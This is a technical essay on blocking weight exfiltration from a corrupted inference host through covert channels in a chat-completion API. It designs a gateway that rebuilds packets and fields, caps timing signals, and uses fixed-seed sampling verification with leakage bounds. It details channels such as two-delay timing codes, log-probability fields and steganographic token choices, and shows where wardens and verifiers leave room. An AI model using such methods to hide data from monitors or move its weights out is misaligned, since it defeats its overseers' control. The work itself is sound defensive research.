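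Fisk and colleagues wrote software that exploited covert channels in network protocols, and a warden that blocked those channels. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001), where the project ran, said that known semantics gave high assurance of eliminating "any" covert channel in structured carriers. In their later paper, Fisk and colleagues claim this only for "certain" channels, which is easier to believe because a specification rarely settles exactly when a sender must transmit.

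Lewandowski and colleagues measured the delay added by a more elaborate warden. One of their targets was an IPv6 header that lists routers for a packet to visit, where a sender can hide data disguised as 128-bit addresses. The warden first checks that each address begins with the bits 001, as usable addresses do. Random data fails this check seven times out of eight. The warden then compares the addresses with the network's actual routers. A sender who knows the network can still encode data by listing real routers in a chosen order, but with 16 routers to choose from, each address carries only 4 bits instead of 128. The warden increased round-trip times by about 3 percent, below the researchers' limit of 5 percent.

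### Editing packets or building new ones

A normalizer or warden edits the host's packet, while the gateway's own network software builds a new one from scratch. The table compares norm's rules with what happens when the gateway terminates the TCP connection.

| What the host can set | Room for data | What norm does | What the gateway sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP identifier | 16 bits per packet | scrambles it (planned) | its own value |
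| Time to live | up to 8 bits per packet | raises low values, passes high ones | a constant |
| IP options | up to 40 bytes per packet | removes them (planned) | none |
| Urgent pointer with its flag off | 16 bits per packet | sets it to zero | zero |
| Initial sequence number | 32 bits per connection | passes it | its own random number |
| Division of the data into TCP segments | varies | passes it | its own division |

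In the last column, no value comes from the host, and the same would be true of any header field added to TCP in the future. By the standard of minimal requisite fidelity, a chat customer doesn't need the host's headers to be accurate, only a few values in the message inside. Customers can no longer run traceroute to the inference host, but this doesn't matter, and most providers would probably prefer that.

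Encryption increases the difference between the two approaches. TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic, detects any change to the data it protects, so a normalizer without the keys can't edit that data. Lewandowski and colleagues face the same problem with IPsec, which encrypts or authenticates individual packets, because altering a protected header may cause the receiver to discard the packet. The gateway ends the host's TLS session, so the host's random session values, record lengths and record padding also stop there.

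The gateway has to store much more than a normalizer does. For each response, it holds the state of two connections, the encryption keys for both, data that the customer's machine has not yet acknowledged, pieces from the host that arrived out of order, and the message it is still parsing. If 2,000 responses start every second and each lasts ten seconds, 20,000 are open at once. With 64 kilobytes of buffer on each side, they need about 2.6 gigabytes in total, which a modern server can easily hold.

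An attacker can try to fill this memory. When norm runs short, it creates records only for connections that have carried traffic from an internal machine, because internal machines are trusted. In a weight gateway the internal machine is the suspect, so the gateway should give each host a fixed memory allowance and cut off any host that exceeds it.

Restarts are also harder for a gateway than for norm. After a restart, norm can test whether an unfamiliar connection is real by removing the data from a packet, forwarding the rest, and checking whether the internal machine acknowledges it. A gateway that has lost its encryption keys and half-parsed messages has to drop every open response, and customers must resend their requests.

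### What the rebuilt packets still reveal

Rebuilding the packets leaves the timing and ordering channels open. The gateway may also pass on the host's choice of how much text to put in each chunk.

Encryption does little to hide packet lengths and timing. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) models an encrypted packet's length as a fixed function of the original length and notes that TLS 1.3 and QUIC, a newer transport protocol, leave timing almost unchanged. Streamed chat is especially revealing. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that models usually generate tokens at steady intervals, so an eavesdropper can estimate how many tokens a packet contains and how many characters they have. When several tokens share a packet, the eavesdropper sees only their combined length.

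*Whisper Leak* (2025) measured how well an eavesdropper can use packet sizes and timings to find conversations of interest. It scored the attack by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards a classifier for finding those conversations without raising false alarms and is 100 percent for a perfect classifier. Against GPT-4o mini with no defence, the attack scored about 98 percent. The servers in this study leaked by accident, but a corrupted host can choose its delays to be as readable as possible.

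#### A code made of two delays

Suppose the host produces a token every 20 milliseconds and sends each one as a separate chunk, and the gateway forwards each chunk as soon as it has checked it. The corrupted software uses a gap of 20 milliseconds for a 0 and 40 milliseconds for a 1. To send a weight stored as the four bits 1011, it releases the next four tokens after 40, 20, 40 and 40 milliseconds. Each chunk contains ordinary text and passes the schema. Since the gateway takes about the same time to check each chunk, the gaps stay about the same, and the accomplice's program records 1011.

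A 500-token response carries 500 bits this way, or 125 four-bit weights. If half the bits are zeros and half are ones, the response takes 15 seconds instead of 10, and a customer would attribute the delay to a busy server. Sending a one-terabyte model takes 16 billion of these responses. The whole service, at 2,000 responses a second, would produce them in 93 days, and an accomplice who buys one percent of the traffic would need 25 years. Counting only a tenth of the model's size, as RAND advises, reduces that to two and a half years. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in a single response.

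Random delays in the network help less than one might hope. If the accomplice misreads a fraction *p* of the gaps, and errors are equally likely for zeros and ones, each gap still carries

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

At *p* = 0.11, each gap carries half a bit. The host can compensate by repeating data or using an error-correcting code, which takes about twice as many responses. Even at *p* = 0.25, each gap carries nearly a fifth of a bit.

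### Padding, batching and fixed intervals

*Whisper Leak* examines three defences. Random padding, which OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted, adds filler text so that packet sizes vary unpredictably. Token batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection adds dummy packets at random moments. On the provider hardest to protect, batches of five tokens lowered the attack's score from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, and injection lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent. Both reductions are small, and they were measured against an eavesdropper who cannot read the packets.

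The accomplice in a weight theft is a customer and can decrypt everything. Customers' software has to recognize filler and dummy packets to discard them, so the accomplice can discard them too and study the rest. The gateway therefore has to set packet features such as size itself instead of leaving them to the host. To control sizes, it can ignore the host's chunks, collect the tokens and cut the text into new chunks of ten tokens each. The host still controls the length of the whole answer, but that is part of the content, and changing the packets can't hide it. If the provider also worries about eavesdroppers, it can pad every chunk to one fixed size, which uses some extra bandwidth.

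To limit timing signals, the gateway can buffer tokens and send them in chunks at fixed intervals. The clock has to start when the customer's request arrives, because the host could otherwise signal through the delay before its first token. If the buffer runs empty, the gateway ends the response with an error, because letting the stream pause and resume would allow the host to signal at every interval.

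The next table compares the options for a 500-token answer. The first token reaches the gateway 0.3 seconds after the request, and another follows every 20 milliseconds if the host adds no delay.

| What the gateway does | First words | Last words | What timing can carry, with two delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards each token at once | 0.3 s | 10.3 s | 500 bits |
| Sends ten tokens as soon as it has them | 0.5 s | 10.3 s | 50 bits |
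| Sends ten tokens every 0.4 s, starting at 1 s, and stops if the host is late | 1 s | 20.6 s | under 6 bits |
| Sends the whole answer at 15 s, or an error | 15 s | 15 s | 1 bit |

In the third row, the host can only choose which of the 50 intervals to fail at, if any, so each response has 51 possible outcomes. Leaking the terabyte would then take about 1.4 trillion responses, or 22 years of the entire service's output. Batching alone is weaker than it appears in the second row, because a host with fewer gaps can use four or eight different delays in each.

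The settings in the third row double the time until the last word arrives, but a person reading along may hardly mind. Ten tokens every 0.4 seconds is about 19 English words a second, several times faster than most people read. The extra 0.7 seconds at the start is more noticeable. The full ten seconds affects programs that wait for the complete answer and people who skip to the end. *Whisper Leak* favors packet injection over constant timing because injection keeps tokens arriving at full speed.

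A fixed schedule also limits the host's control over the order of responses. Each answer starts one second after its request and proceeds at the same pace, so the host can change the order only by shortening an answer or causing an error.

The schedule needs to leave time for the gateway's own processing. Handley and colleagues could treat an attack that overloads the normalizer's processor as minor, because it only slows packets down and lets no ambiguity through. In a weight gateway, a slowdown is a signal, because a host could send one customer's response in a form that is unusually slow to parse and so delay another customer's chunks. The gateway prevents this if it finishes even its slowest permitted parsing before the next chunk is due.

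Even an honest host may take several seconds to produce the first token when demand peaks and requests queue for a free processor. A gateway that starts every answer at one second would turn each of these delays into an error. To avoid these errors, the provider can buy spare hardware or start every answer later, including those that were ready early.

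## A gateway for a chat-completion service, field by field

Once the gateway has discarded the host's packets, it needs a rule for handling each field of the message they carried. The following design is hypothetical. It uses OpenAI's chat-completion format, which many other providers have copied, in the version produced by vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers. The example service again produces 2,000 responses a second, each 500 tokens long, and its model picks every token from a vocabulary of 128,000.

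### The documented fields

For the question about Australia's capital, an honest host might send this:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

{"id":"chatcmpl-5f0c91...", "object":"chat.completion",
 "created":1791331200, "model":"example-model",
 "choices":[{"index":0,
   "message":{"role":"assistant","content":"Canberra."},
   "logprobs":null, "finish_reason":"stop"}],
 "system_fingerprint":null,
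 "usage":{"prompt_tokens":14,"completion_tokens":3,"total_tokens":17}}
```

The body has seven top-level fields. OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for the format, lists ten, adding `service_tier`, `metadata` and `moderation`. vLLM omits `metadata` and `moderation` from that list and adds `prompt_logprobs`, `prompt_token_ids` and `kv_transfer_params`, for a total of eleven. `kv_transfer_params` helps when several servers share the work on one request, and it is a dictionary that accepts any keys and values. A provider that copied vLLM's definition into its schema would therefore let a hostile host put arbitrary data in a permitted field.

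OpenAI's own list needs trimming too. `metadata` holds up to 16 labels, each with a name of up to 64 characters and a value of up to 512, for a maximum of 9,216 characters in total. The customer supplies these labels, so the gateway can copy them from the request and ignore the host's version.

Some fields appear only on request. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, a customer can ask for the token numbers, the full formatted prompt, or labels showing which version of the weights produced each part of the answer. The gateway rejects requests that use these options and treats the fields as unknown if they arrive anyway.

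### What the gateway does with each part

The gateway generates some values itself, such as the identifier and the time. It computes others, such as the token counts, from the answer, and drops fields that customers can do without. Where it has to accept a value from the host, it allows only values on a list.

The table shows the result for a 500-token answer. The "before" column counts the bits a hostile host could hide if a proxy forwarded the message unchanged, and "no limit" means only the maximum message size limits that number. The figure for `content` assumes 2,250 characters, about what 500 English tokens produce. Each character can carry roughly 20 bits because Unicode allows about 1.1 million different characters.

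| Part of the response | What a hostile host can vary | What the gateway does | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | names, values, number, order | writes its own | no limit | 0 |
| `id` | the random part | generates its own | 128 | 0 |
| `created` | the time, by a minute either way | uses its own clock | 7 | 0 |
| `model` | any string | copies the name from the request | no limit | 0 |
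| `content` | any characters | builds the text from token numbers | 45,000 | 8,483 |
| `finish_reason` | one of five words | works out the reason | 2.3 | 0 |
| `usage` | three 32-bit counts | counts the tokens | 96 | 0 |
| `logprobs` | five 64-bit numbers per token | drops them | 160,000 | 0 |
| Error text | any wording | sends a fixed message | no limit | under 1 |
| Unknown fields | anything | refuses the response | no limit | 0 |
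| Key order | the order of seven top-level keys | always uses the same order | 12.3 | 0 |
| Spacing | spaces and line breaks | writes none | no limit | 0 |
| Number formatting | `17`, `17.0`, `17e0` or `1.7e1`, for each of five numbers | writes plain integers | 10 | 0 |

The gateway also drops `system_fingerprint`, which OpenAI has deprecated, and fills in `service_tier` from its own records if customers need it.

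**Headers.** A response needs only a status line, a content type and something to mark where the body ends. The gateway writes all of these. It also refuses compressed bodies, because a host can compress the same text in many ways and a small compressed body can expand until it fills the gateway's memory.

NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* describes a router that already applies a similar rule to traffic going the other way. When sandboxed code sends a request to a model provider, the router forwards only approved headers, two in OpenAI's case, and strips the rest.

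**Finish reason and usage.** The finish reason is `stop` if the model emits its end-of-text token and `length` if the answer reaches the customer's limit first. The gateway can detect both conditions and count the tokens, including any hidden reasoning that it removes before the customer sees the answer. It can't check how many prompt tokens the host found in its cache, a number that some providers use to calculate discounts. The safest choice is to leave that number out of the response and apply the discount to the monthly bill, using rounded totals.

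**Log-probabilities.** A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token. Returning five per token, at 64 bits each, adds 20,000 bytes to a 500-token answer, about 19 times as much data as the tokens themselves can carry. Customers may be able to request more than five. OpenAI gives real values only for the 20 most likely tokens, but vLLM accepts a setting of −1, which returns values for the whole vocabulary. If the server's operator allowed that, a single answer would contain 512 megabytes of numbers, and about 2,000 answers could carry a one-terabyte model.

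Rounding each value to 8 bits doesn't help enough, because five values per token still come to 2,500 bytes, more than twice the capacity of the tokens. A provider whose customers need confidence scores could return one per token, rounded to 16 levels, which would add 250 bytes and raise the total by about a quarter.

**Errors.** When a customer asks for a model that doesn't exist, vLLM sends an error that repeats up to 256 characters of the requested name. A hostile host could put other text in place of the name. The gateway therefore checks the model name before it contacts the host, and replaces every error from the host with the same fixed text.

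An error can still carry information, but a response that stops early loses its remaining tokens, so errors add less than one bit to the maximum.

### How much the tokens can carry

One choice among 128,000 tokens carries log₂ 128,000 ≈ 16.97 bits. A 500-token answer therefore carries at most

500 × 16.97 ≈ 8,483 bits ≈ 1,060 bytes.

Letting the host choose the length adds almost nothing to the data it can send, because possible answers of exactly 500 tokens outnumber all shorter ones by about 128,000 to one. Everything else in the outgoing message either comes from the gateway's own records or follows from the tokens, so the message can't hold more of the host's data than the tokens did. Timing is a separate channel, which the fixed schedule described earlier limits to under 6 bits per response.

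Sending out a one-terabyte model at 1,060 bytes per response would take about 943 million responses. It would take about one million if each response also carried a one-megabyte `debug` field.

That is a large improvement, but the service is busy enough to send the required 943 million responses in five and a half days if every response carried stolen data. An accomplice who buys one percent of the traffic would need about a year and a half, or 55 days if a tenth of the model's size is enough, as RAND advises planners to assume. The cost wouldn't deter a well-funded thief either. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, the 472 billion output tokens needed for the full model would cost about $2.4 million, a small fraction of the $78 million reported for training GPT-4.

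These figures assume that the host uses all 17 bits of every token, which would turn its answers into random words. The accomplice is the only customer who would see them, but a machine that could roughly predict the model's correct output could easily detect them. A host that hides data in readable text has far fewer choices at each token, so the leak takes longer.

Returning log-probabilities would undo much of this. With five 64-bit values per token, each response would carry about 21,000 bytes, and the whole service could leak the terabyte in under seven hours. Dropping `logprobs` probably improves security more than any other decision in the table that removes an ordinary feature.

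### JSON text or token numbers

The gateway and the host don't have to communicate in the format customers see. The host can either send the usual JSON, which the gateway parses and rebuilds, or send only a sequence of token numbers, which the gateway turns into text.

JSON is convenient because the inference software already produces it. But its parser has to handle nested objects, quoted strings, escape codes, numbers with exponents and duplicate keys, all in bytes that an attacker may have written. Even a perfect parser only loosely limits how much information the content can carry. The gateway can limit the number of characters, but 2,250 characters can carry 45,000 bits, more than five times as much as 500 tokens. A host could fill the answer with rare Chinese characters and obscure symbols, and the message would still fit the schema.

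The gateway could restore the tighter limit by converting the text back to tokens and counting them. This is harder than converting tokens to text, because it requires choosing where to split each word. The gateway's count may also differ from the host's, since several token sequences can spell the same text. For example, "Canberra" might be one token, or "Can" followed by "berra".

With token numbers, each token can take exactly three bytes. The parser reads three bytes as an integer, checks that it is below 128,000, and looks up the matching text in a table. It needs no stack or rules for quotation marks, and the only value it can reject is a number outside the range. The 500-token answer takes 1,500 bytes. This check could also run on an FPGA, which would make the arrangement much like the transform-and-verify guards that governments use.

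The check against 128,000 is essential because three bytes can represent 16.8 million values. Without it, a host could send 24 bits per token if a later step passed the numbers on.

#### vLLM's token interface

vLLM already supports most of this division of labour. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* describes an engine that takes token numbers in and gives token numbers out, while a separate server without GPUs, the processors that run the model, handles text. The documentation gives operational reasons for the split, such as letting other software reuse the text processing, not security reasons. A companion interface in vLLM's *Derenderer APIs* turns the engine's token numbers back into an ordinary chat completion.

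A provider could build a gateway on this, but would have to make changes. The engine's messages are still JSON, and in vLLM the outer object has its own `kv_transfer_params` field, which is again a free-form dictionary. Each answer inside that object can also include `routed_experts`, an encoded string for models made up of many specialized sub-networks, called experts. It records which experts processed each token. For a model with 60 layers and eight experts per token, this would be about 240,000 bytes over a 500-token answer, more than 200 times the amount of data the tokens themselves can carry. vLLM's definition of the format rejects negative token numbers but sets no upper limit, and it allows `finish_reason` to be any string.

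The derenderer also trusts the engine in several places. It passes on whatever `stop_reason` the engine supplies, which can be any string or number. If the caller doesn't provide the prompt length, vLLM uses the engine's figure. Both are acceptable when the engine is trustworthy. A weight gateway would have to supply every such value from its own records and accept only token numbers from the engine.

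One drawback of token numbers is that the gateway needs the right table for each model, so adding a model with a new vocabulary requires updating the gateway. Some tokenizers also need context. According to vLLM, with Llama 2 and Phi-3, a program that decodes the answer without the end of the prompt loses the first token's leading space. The gateway can avoid this because it already has the prompt. The format also doesn't cover services that return images or sound. For a text service, these drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of removing the JSON parser from the side that faces the host.

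### The algorithm

The pseudocode below handles one streamed response. It uses the fixed schedule from earlier, with ten tokens every 0.4 seconds, starting one second after the request. `TABLE` maps each token to its bytes, and `END` is the end-of-text token.

```
VOCAB = 128000                     # valid numbers are 0 to 127999

serve(raw_request):
    arrived = clock()
    r       = check_request(raw_request)   # model, limit, tools, options
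    r.id    = random_id()
    prompt  = tokenize(r.messages)
    link    = host.start(prompt, r.limit, r.sampling)

    due = arrived + 1.0 s
    count = 0;  held = empty;  reason = none

    while reason is none:
        wait_until(due - 0.1 s)
        data = held
        repeat 10 times:
            n = link.take(3 bytes)         # does not wait for more
            if n is missing:   return refuse(r, link, due, "late")
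            if n >= VOCAB:     return refuse(r, link, due, "range")
            count = count + 1
            if n == END:
                reason = "stop";    exit repeat
            data = data + TABLE[n]
            if count == r.limit:
                reason = "length";  exit repeat

        text, held = split_whole_characters(data, final = (reason != none))
        chunk = write_chunk(r.id, arrived, r.model, text, reason)
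        wait_until(due)
        send(r.customer, chunk)
        due = due + 0.4 s

    send(r.customer, write_usage(r.id, length(prompt), count))
    link.close()                           # leftover bytes raise an alarm

refuse(r, link, due, rule):
    link.close()
    log(r.id, rule)
    add_failure(link.host)
    wait_until(due)
    send(r.customer, FIXED_ERROR)
```

`write_chunk` fills in a template with one key order and no spacing, and escapes each character in only one way. The host contributes only `text` and, indirectly, `reason` to the chunk. If the customer doesn't want streaming, the gateway runs the same loop but stores the text and sends the complete answer at a fixed time.

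The gateway has no separate character limit because the token limit and the longest entry in `TABLE` together already set one. The gateway must cap `r.limit` itself, or a customer could ask for an answer long enough to fill the gateway's memory. It holds a refusal until the next scheduled moment, because an immediate error would show the accomplice exactly when the bad token arrived. `add_failure` lets the operators remove a host that causes too many errors.

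When many responses share a cable, the host labels each batch of tokens with the gateway's own request number. The gateway checks that number against its open requests and then discards the number.

#### Streaming complications

A streamed response in the ordinary format repeats the identifier, time and model name in every chunk. If a proxy forwarded 500 one-token chunks, the host could choose a new key order for each. With seven keys, the key orders could carry 6,150 bits, nearly three-quarters as much as the tokens. Writing every chunk from a template removes this channel.

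A batch can also end in the middle of a character, because an emoji or a Chinese character may take several tokens. The gateway keeps the unfinished bytes in `held` and puts them at the start of the next batch. If the answer ends mid-character, the gateway replaces those bytes with the standard symbol for an unreadable character.

Customers can also supply stop strings, pieces of text that end the answer when they appear. vLLM rejects stop strings when its derenderer streams, because a stop string may begin in one chunk and finish in the next, after the first has already been sent. A gateway could support them by holding back any text that might begin a stop string, but refusing them for streamed answers is simpler and avoids adding more code that processes text the host controls.

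vLLM's derenderer keeps no memory between chunks. Its caller sends back a record of the stream so far with each new chunk. In a weight gateway, the caller has to be the gateway itself. If the host made the calls, it could alter the record or the original request partway through an answer.

### Tool calls and structured output

A customer's program may describe a tool, such as a weather lookup, and the model can reply with the tool's name and arguments in JSON. Customers can also request structured output, which is an answer that fits a JSON schema they supply.

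Even an uncompromised model can make mistakes in this inner JSON. OpenAI warns that arguments aren't always valid JSON and may include parameters that the customer never defined. Many customers' programs can handle these mistakes, but a strict gateway that parsed the arguments and rewrote them in canonical form, as it would the outer message, would turn the mistakes into errors.

The gateway also gains little security by parsing the arguments. A host can hide data in them with extra spaces or odd key order, but only by using tokens, which the 17-bit limit already covers. The gateway can therefore treat arguments and structured output as plain text, put them in a properly escaped string, and apply the same token limit. It generates the identifier for each tool call and accepts a tool's name only if that name appears in the customer's request.

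The gateway still has to find the tool call. Different models mark tool calls and hidden reasoning in different ways, and inference software has a separate parser for each kind of model. In vLLM, a parser with the wrong settings doesn't report an error. vLLM's documentation warns that it divides reasoning, answer and tool calls differently, which could show a customer the model's hidden reasoning.

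These parsers are complicated and read text that an attacker may have chosen. *Inference Engines Are a Security Boundary* (Lin, 2026), published by the gateway vendor API7.ai, advises treating every response and tool-call structure as untrusted, even if the model is approved. The parsers should therefore run after the range check, on a separate machine or at least in a separate process, so that a flaw in a parser doesn't let an attacker change the check.

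With this order, a hijacked tool-call parser can't release more data than the range check let through, provided it has no other connection to the host. But it could make the theft much harder to notice. The host might send a customer's 100-token answer followed by 400 tokens of weights, and the parser could remove the 400 tokens, save them and later send them to the accomplice. Every customer's traffic would then help carry the model out, while the customers still got normal answers. To catch this, the provider can compare the number of tokens that passed the range check with the number in the final responses, using a machine that the parser can't alter.

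### Where encryption ends

The customer's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, or at an API server between the gateway and the internet. The host's connection also ends at the gateway but uses different keys. The gateway holds the prompt, the answer, and any hidden reasoning in readable form.

The gateway must have the decryption keys. Encrypted data looks random, so without the keys the gateway couldn't tell an encrypted answer from an encrypted piece of the model. It would have to forward every byte unchanged, and each byte could carry eight bits of stolen data.

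This rules out a privacy feature some customers may want, in which only the host can decrypt the conversation. A provider could offer something similar by running the gateway in hardware that shields its memory from the provider's staff, and letting customers encrypt their prompts to the gateway. The gateway would still read everything, so anyone who broke into it could read customers' conversations, which is another reason to keep conversation text out of its logs.

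The host doesn't need any of the keys used outside. NVIDIA's router removes the caller's credentials and inserts its own before forwarding a request. A weight gateway can do the same with customers' API keys, so a compromised host can't collect them. The host also shouldn't have the private key that identifies the service to customers.

Whether to encrypt the link between the host and the gateway is less clear. Encryption protects prompts from someone who taps the cable, but it requires a large cryptographic library on the gateway, which must process bytes from a hostile host before the range check can run. If the two machines share a locked cabinet and a short cable, leaving the link unencrypted may be safer, because the host-facing code then does little more than read three-byte numbers.

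### Processing cost

vLLM's documentation explains how the derenderer's work grows with the length of an answer but gives no timings. Without a tool-call or reasoning parser, the work per token stays constant. With one, the derenderer starts a new parser for every chunk and replays all the earlier chunks through it, because it keeps no memory between calls. For 500 tokens sent one at a time, that means 125,250 parser calls. In chunks of ten tokens, it falls to 1,275. Some parsers also reread the accumulated text on every call, so in the worst case the work grows with the cube of the answer's length. vLLM calls this a deliberately minimal first version.

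When the derenderer uses such a parser, its caller must also resend the entire prompt with each chunk. For a 100,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the vLLM project estimates that the prompt makes up about 99 percent of the data in each call.

A gateway that keeps each response's parser in memory avoids both problems. It makes 50 parser calls for a 500-token answer sent in ten-token chunks and stores the prompt once, but it uses more memory for each open response.

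The range check and table lookup take little computation. The example service produces a million tokens a second, which arrive as three megabytes of token numbers. Looking up a token and copying a few bytes should take well under a microsecond on a modern processor, so one or two cores could probably do this part for the whole service. The gateway also has to write 100,000 chunks a second, which at about 250 bytes each come to 25 megabytes a second before encryption. Setting up encrypted connections with customers may well take more computation than all the parsing, but the provider's existing API servers already have to do that work.

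## Verifying tokens behind a trusted API server

The host can send up to 8,483 bits through the chat service's gateway in each 500-token answer, and a stricter schema can't reduce that number. It can use some of these bits and still write sensible text, because at many points in an answer several words would do equally well. Rinberg and colleagues describe a simple scheme in which the host sends a 0 by picking the model's most likely next token and a 1 by picking the second most likely. The answer reads naturally and carries 500 bits. More elaborate schemes can hide nearly as many bits as the answer's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's honest output is.

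Reading the text more closely won't solve this. According to a 2002 theorem that Rinberg and colleagues restate, if basic cryptography works, then for every efficient test of the text there is some way of hiding data, possibly a slow one, that the test catches hardly more often than it flags honest text. The thief hides data in the host's random choice of tokens, so the paper proposes to remove that randomness. If a trusted machine fixes the random numbers in advance, usually only one token is correct at each position, and a separate server can check whether the host sent it.

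### Fixed-seed sampling

vLLM and many other inference programs add a random number to each token's logit, the model's score for it, and pick the token with the highest total. This procedure is the Gumbel-max trick, and its random numbers follow a distribution that makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires. A seed is the number from which a random number generator starts, and anyone who has it can reproduce everything the generator produces.

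Suppose a customer asks for a cat's name. With invented numbers, three of the candidates might look like this:

| Token | Logit | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milo | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Luna | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Tiger | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

The model gives Luna the highest probability, but with this seed an honest host returns Milo. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed computes the same totals and also selects Milo.

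Two honest machines still sometimes produce different results, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order in which a GPU adds depends partly on how many other requests it is processing. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also change which experts process a token. None of this would reverse Milo's lead of 0.5, but it could reverse a lead of 0.0001.

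Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and drew the answers as a tree that forks wherever they diverge. About 95 percent of the points in the tree had a single continuation, and nearly all the others had two. With Llama-3.1-8B on a machine they controlled, 99.8 percent had a single continuation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared honest hosts with a verifier and found that over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

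Their score, Token-DiFR, measures how far the host's token trails the winner's total. For the weight-theft problem, the verifier turns this gap into a likelihood, which Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, write as

score = log Φ(−gap / (σ√2)).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ is the assumed size of the numerical noise. The winner scores about −0.7. With σ = 1 and a passing score of −5, a token can trail the winner by about 3.5 and still pass. Luna passes with a score of −1.0, and Tiger fails with −5.8. A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but gives a dishonest host more tokens to choose from.

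A provider could also remove the rounding differences, which would let the verifier require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues point to GPU programs that produce identical results under any load if the model, software and device stay the same. They expect exact matching to fail where several kinds of GPU and software are in use, which is common. A provider that checks only its own hosts might be able to keep machines with the same GPUs and software for verification.

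### Checking a whole answer in one forward pass

In the proposed system, the API server logs each prompt and answer with the model version and seed. An isolated verification server re-checks a random sample of these records, and a security team investigates large discrepancies.

The verification server gives the model the prompt and the host's complete answer as a single input. One forward pass then produces the logits for every position, each based on the tokens that the host actually sent before it. The server adds the seeded random numbers and scores each token. If the server generated the answer again instead, the two texts would diverge after the first harmless difference, and every later token would look wrong.

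This pass processes all positions in parallel, so it uses a GPU more efficiently than generating one token at a time, by a factor of three to five according to Karvonen and colleagues. Checking every answer would therefore add very roughly a fifth to a third to the GPU time spent generating them, and checking one in a hundred would add almost nothing. The advantage shrinks when prompts are long and answers short, because the host also processes the prompt in a single pass.

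A small random sample is enough to detect a thief who sends data often. If one percent of responses carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of containing at least 100. At 2,000 responses a second, the example service would take about ten minutes to check 12,460 responses if it sampled one in a hundred. By then the accomplice would have received about 13 megabytes, even at the full 17 bits per token.

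The check runs after the customer has received the answer, so it can detect a leak but not prevent it. Rinberg and colleagues mention the option of holding each answer until it passes the check and regenerating it if it fails. A gateway that sends complete answers at a fixed time could do this, but one that streams would already have sent most of the text.

The check also finds ordinary faults, so a provider has a reason to pay for it even if nobody ever attacks. Karvonen and colleagues could use 300 tokens to tell almost perfectly whether a host had secretly rounded the model's weights to 4 bits. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went unnoticed for weeks.

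### The security game and the leakage bound

To prove a limit on the leak, Rinberg and colleagues define a game between the attackers and a warden, which is the verifier's rule for flagging responses.

1. The corrupted host and its accomplice agree on a method.
2. The game draws a random seed and a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights.
3. The host receives both and writes a response.
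4. The warden examines the seed and the response. If it flags the response, the attackers lose.
5. Otherwise the accomplice tries to reconstruct the string from the response, and wins only if every bit is right.

A warden is secure at levels α and ε if it flags honest responses with probability at most α, and if no attackers win with probability more than ε above that of a blind guess. The accomplice also knows the seed in the basic game, but not in a restricted version.

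The string is random so that it can't be compressed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses a simple model to show that real weights are easier to steal because they can be compressed.

The leakage bound comes from counting. To be sure of recovering the string, the accomplice needs a different response for each possible string, and each of those responses has to get past the warden. If *A*ₜ is the set of acceptable tokens at position *t*, the number of acceptable responses is the product of the sizes of these sets. The number of bits in a response is therefore at most

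Σₜ log₂ |*A*ₜ|.

A position with one acceptable token adds log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Suppose that a 500-token answer has 470 such positions, 20 with two acceptable tokens, 8 with four and 2 with eight. The host can then hide at most

20 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 42 bits,

or 0.084 bits per token, about one two-hundredth of the 8,483 bits that the gateway allows.

According to Rinberg and colleagues, a careful attacker with the seed could probably come close to such a limit. They also prove limits for an accomplice without the seed, using a simplified warden that accepts *q* tokens at a fraction *p* of positions and one token everywhere else. Their experiments suggest *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2. The leak stays close to *p* log₂ *q* = 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits per answer, if the random numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it and the host has little time to search for answers with unusually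 many positions where the warden accepts *q* tokens.

Another theorem covers a setup in which the host must commit to each token before a trusted machine releases the random numbers for the next. The printed formula for the limit is log₂ *q* − *h*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(*q* − 1), where *h* is the binary entropy function. For the same *p* and *q*, this gives 0.86 bits per token, forty times the leak allowed by a less strict setup. The formula probably contains an error, because the stricter setup should have the tightest limit of all.

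### The experiment

Rinberg and colleagues measured how much room honest answers would leave for the best possible attacker. They did not run an attack, so they didn't have to guess what an attacker would do. They took 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chat conversations, and had four open models continue each one for up to 500 tokens. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-3B, with 3 billion weights, to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion.

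The likelihood score alone wasn't reliable enough, because about 0.1 percent of correctly chosen tokens on the large Qwen model got the worst possible score. The researchers added a second test, the token's rank by its logit before the random numbers are applied. A token that passes the likelihood test is safe. One that fails is suspicious if it ranks among the model's top choices, such as the top eight, and dangerous if it ranks lower. Tiger would be suspicious rather than dangerous if it was the model's third choice.

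In the leakage count, a suspicious token adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits and a dangerous token adds the full 17 bits. The scheme works only if someone responds when suspicious tokens become common. A host that used the top eight tokens at every position would never produce a dangerous one, and could leak 1,500 bits per answer. The paper leaves each provider to decide how to combine scores across tokens and when to raise an alarm.

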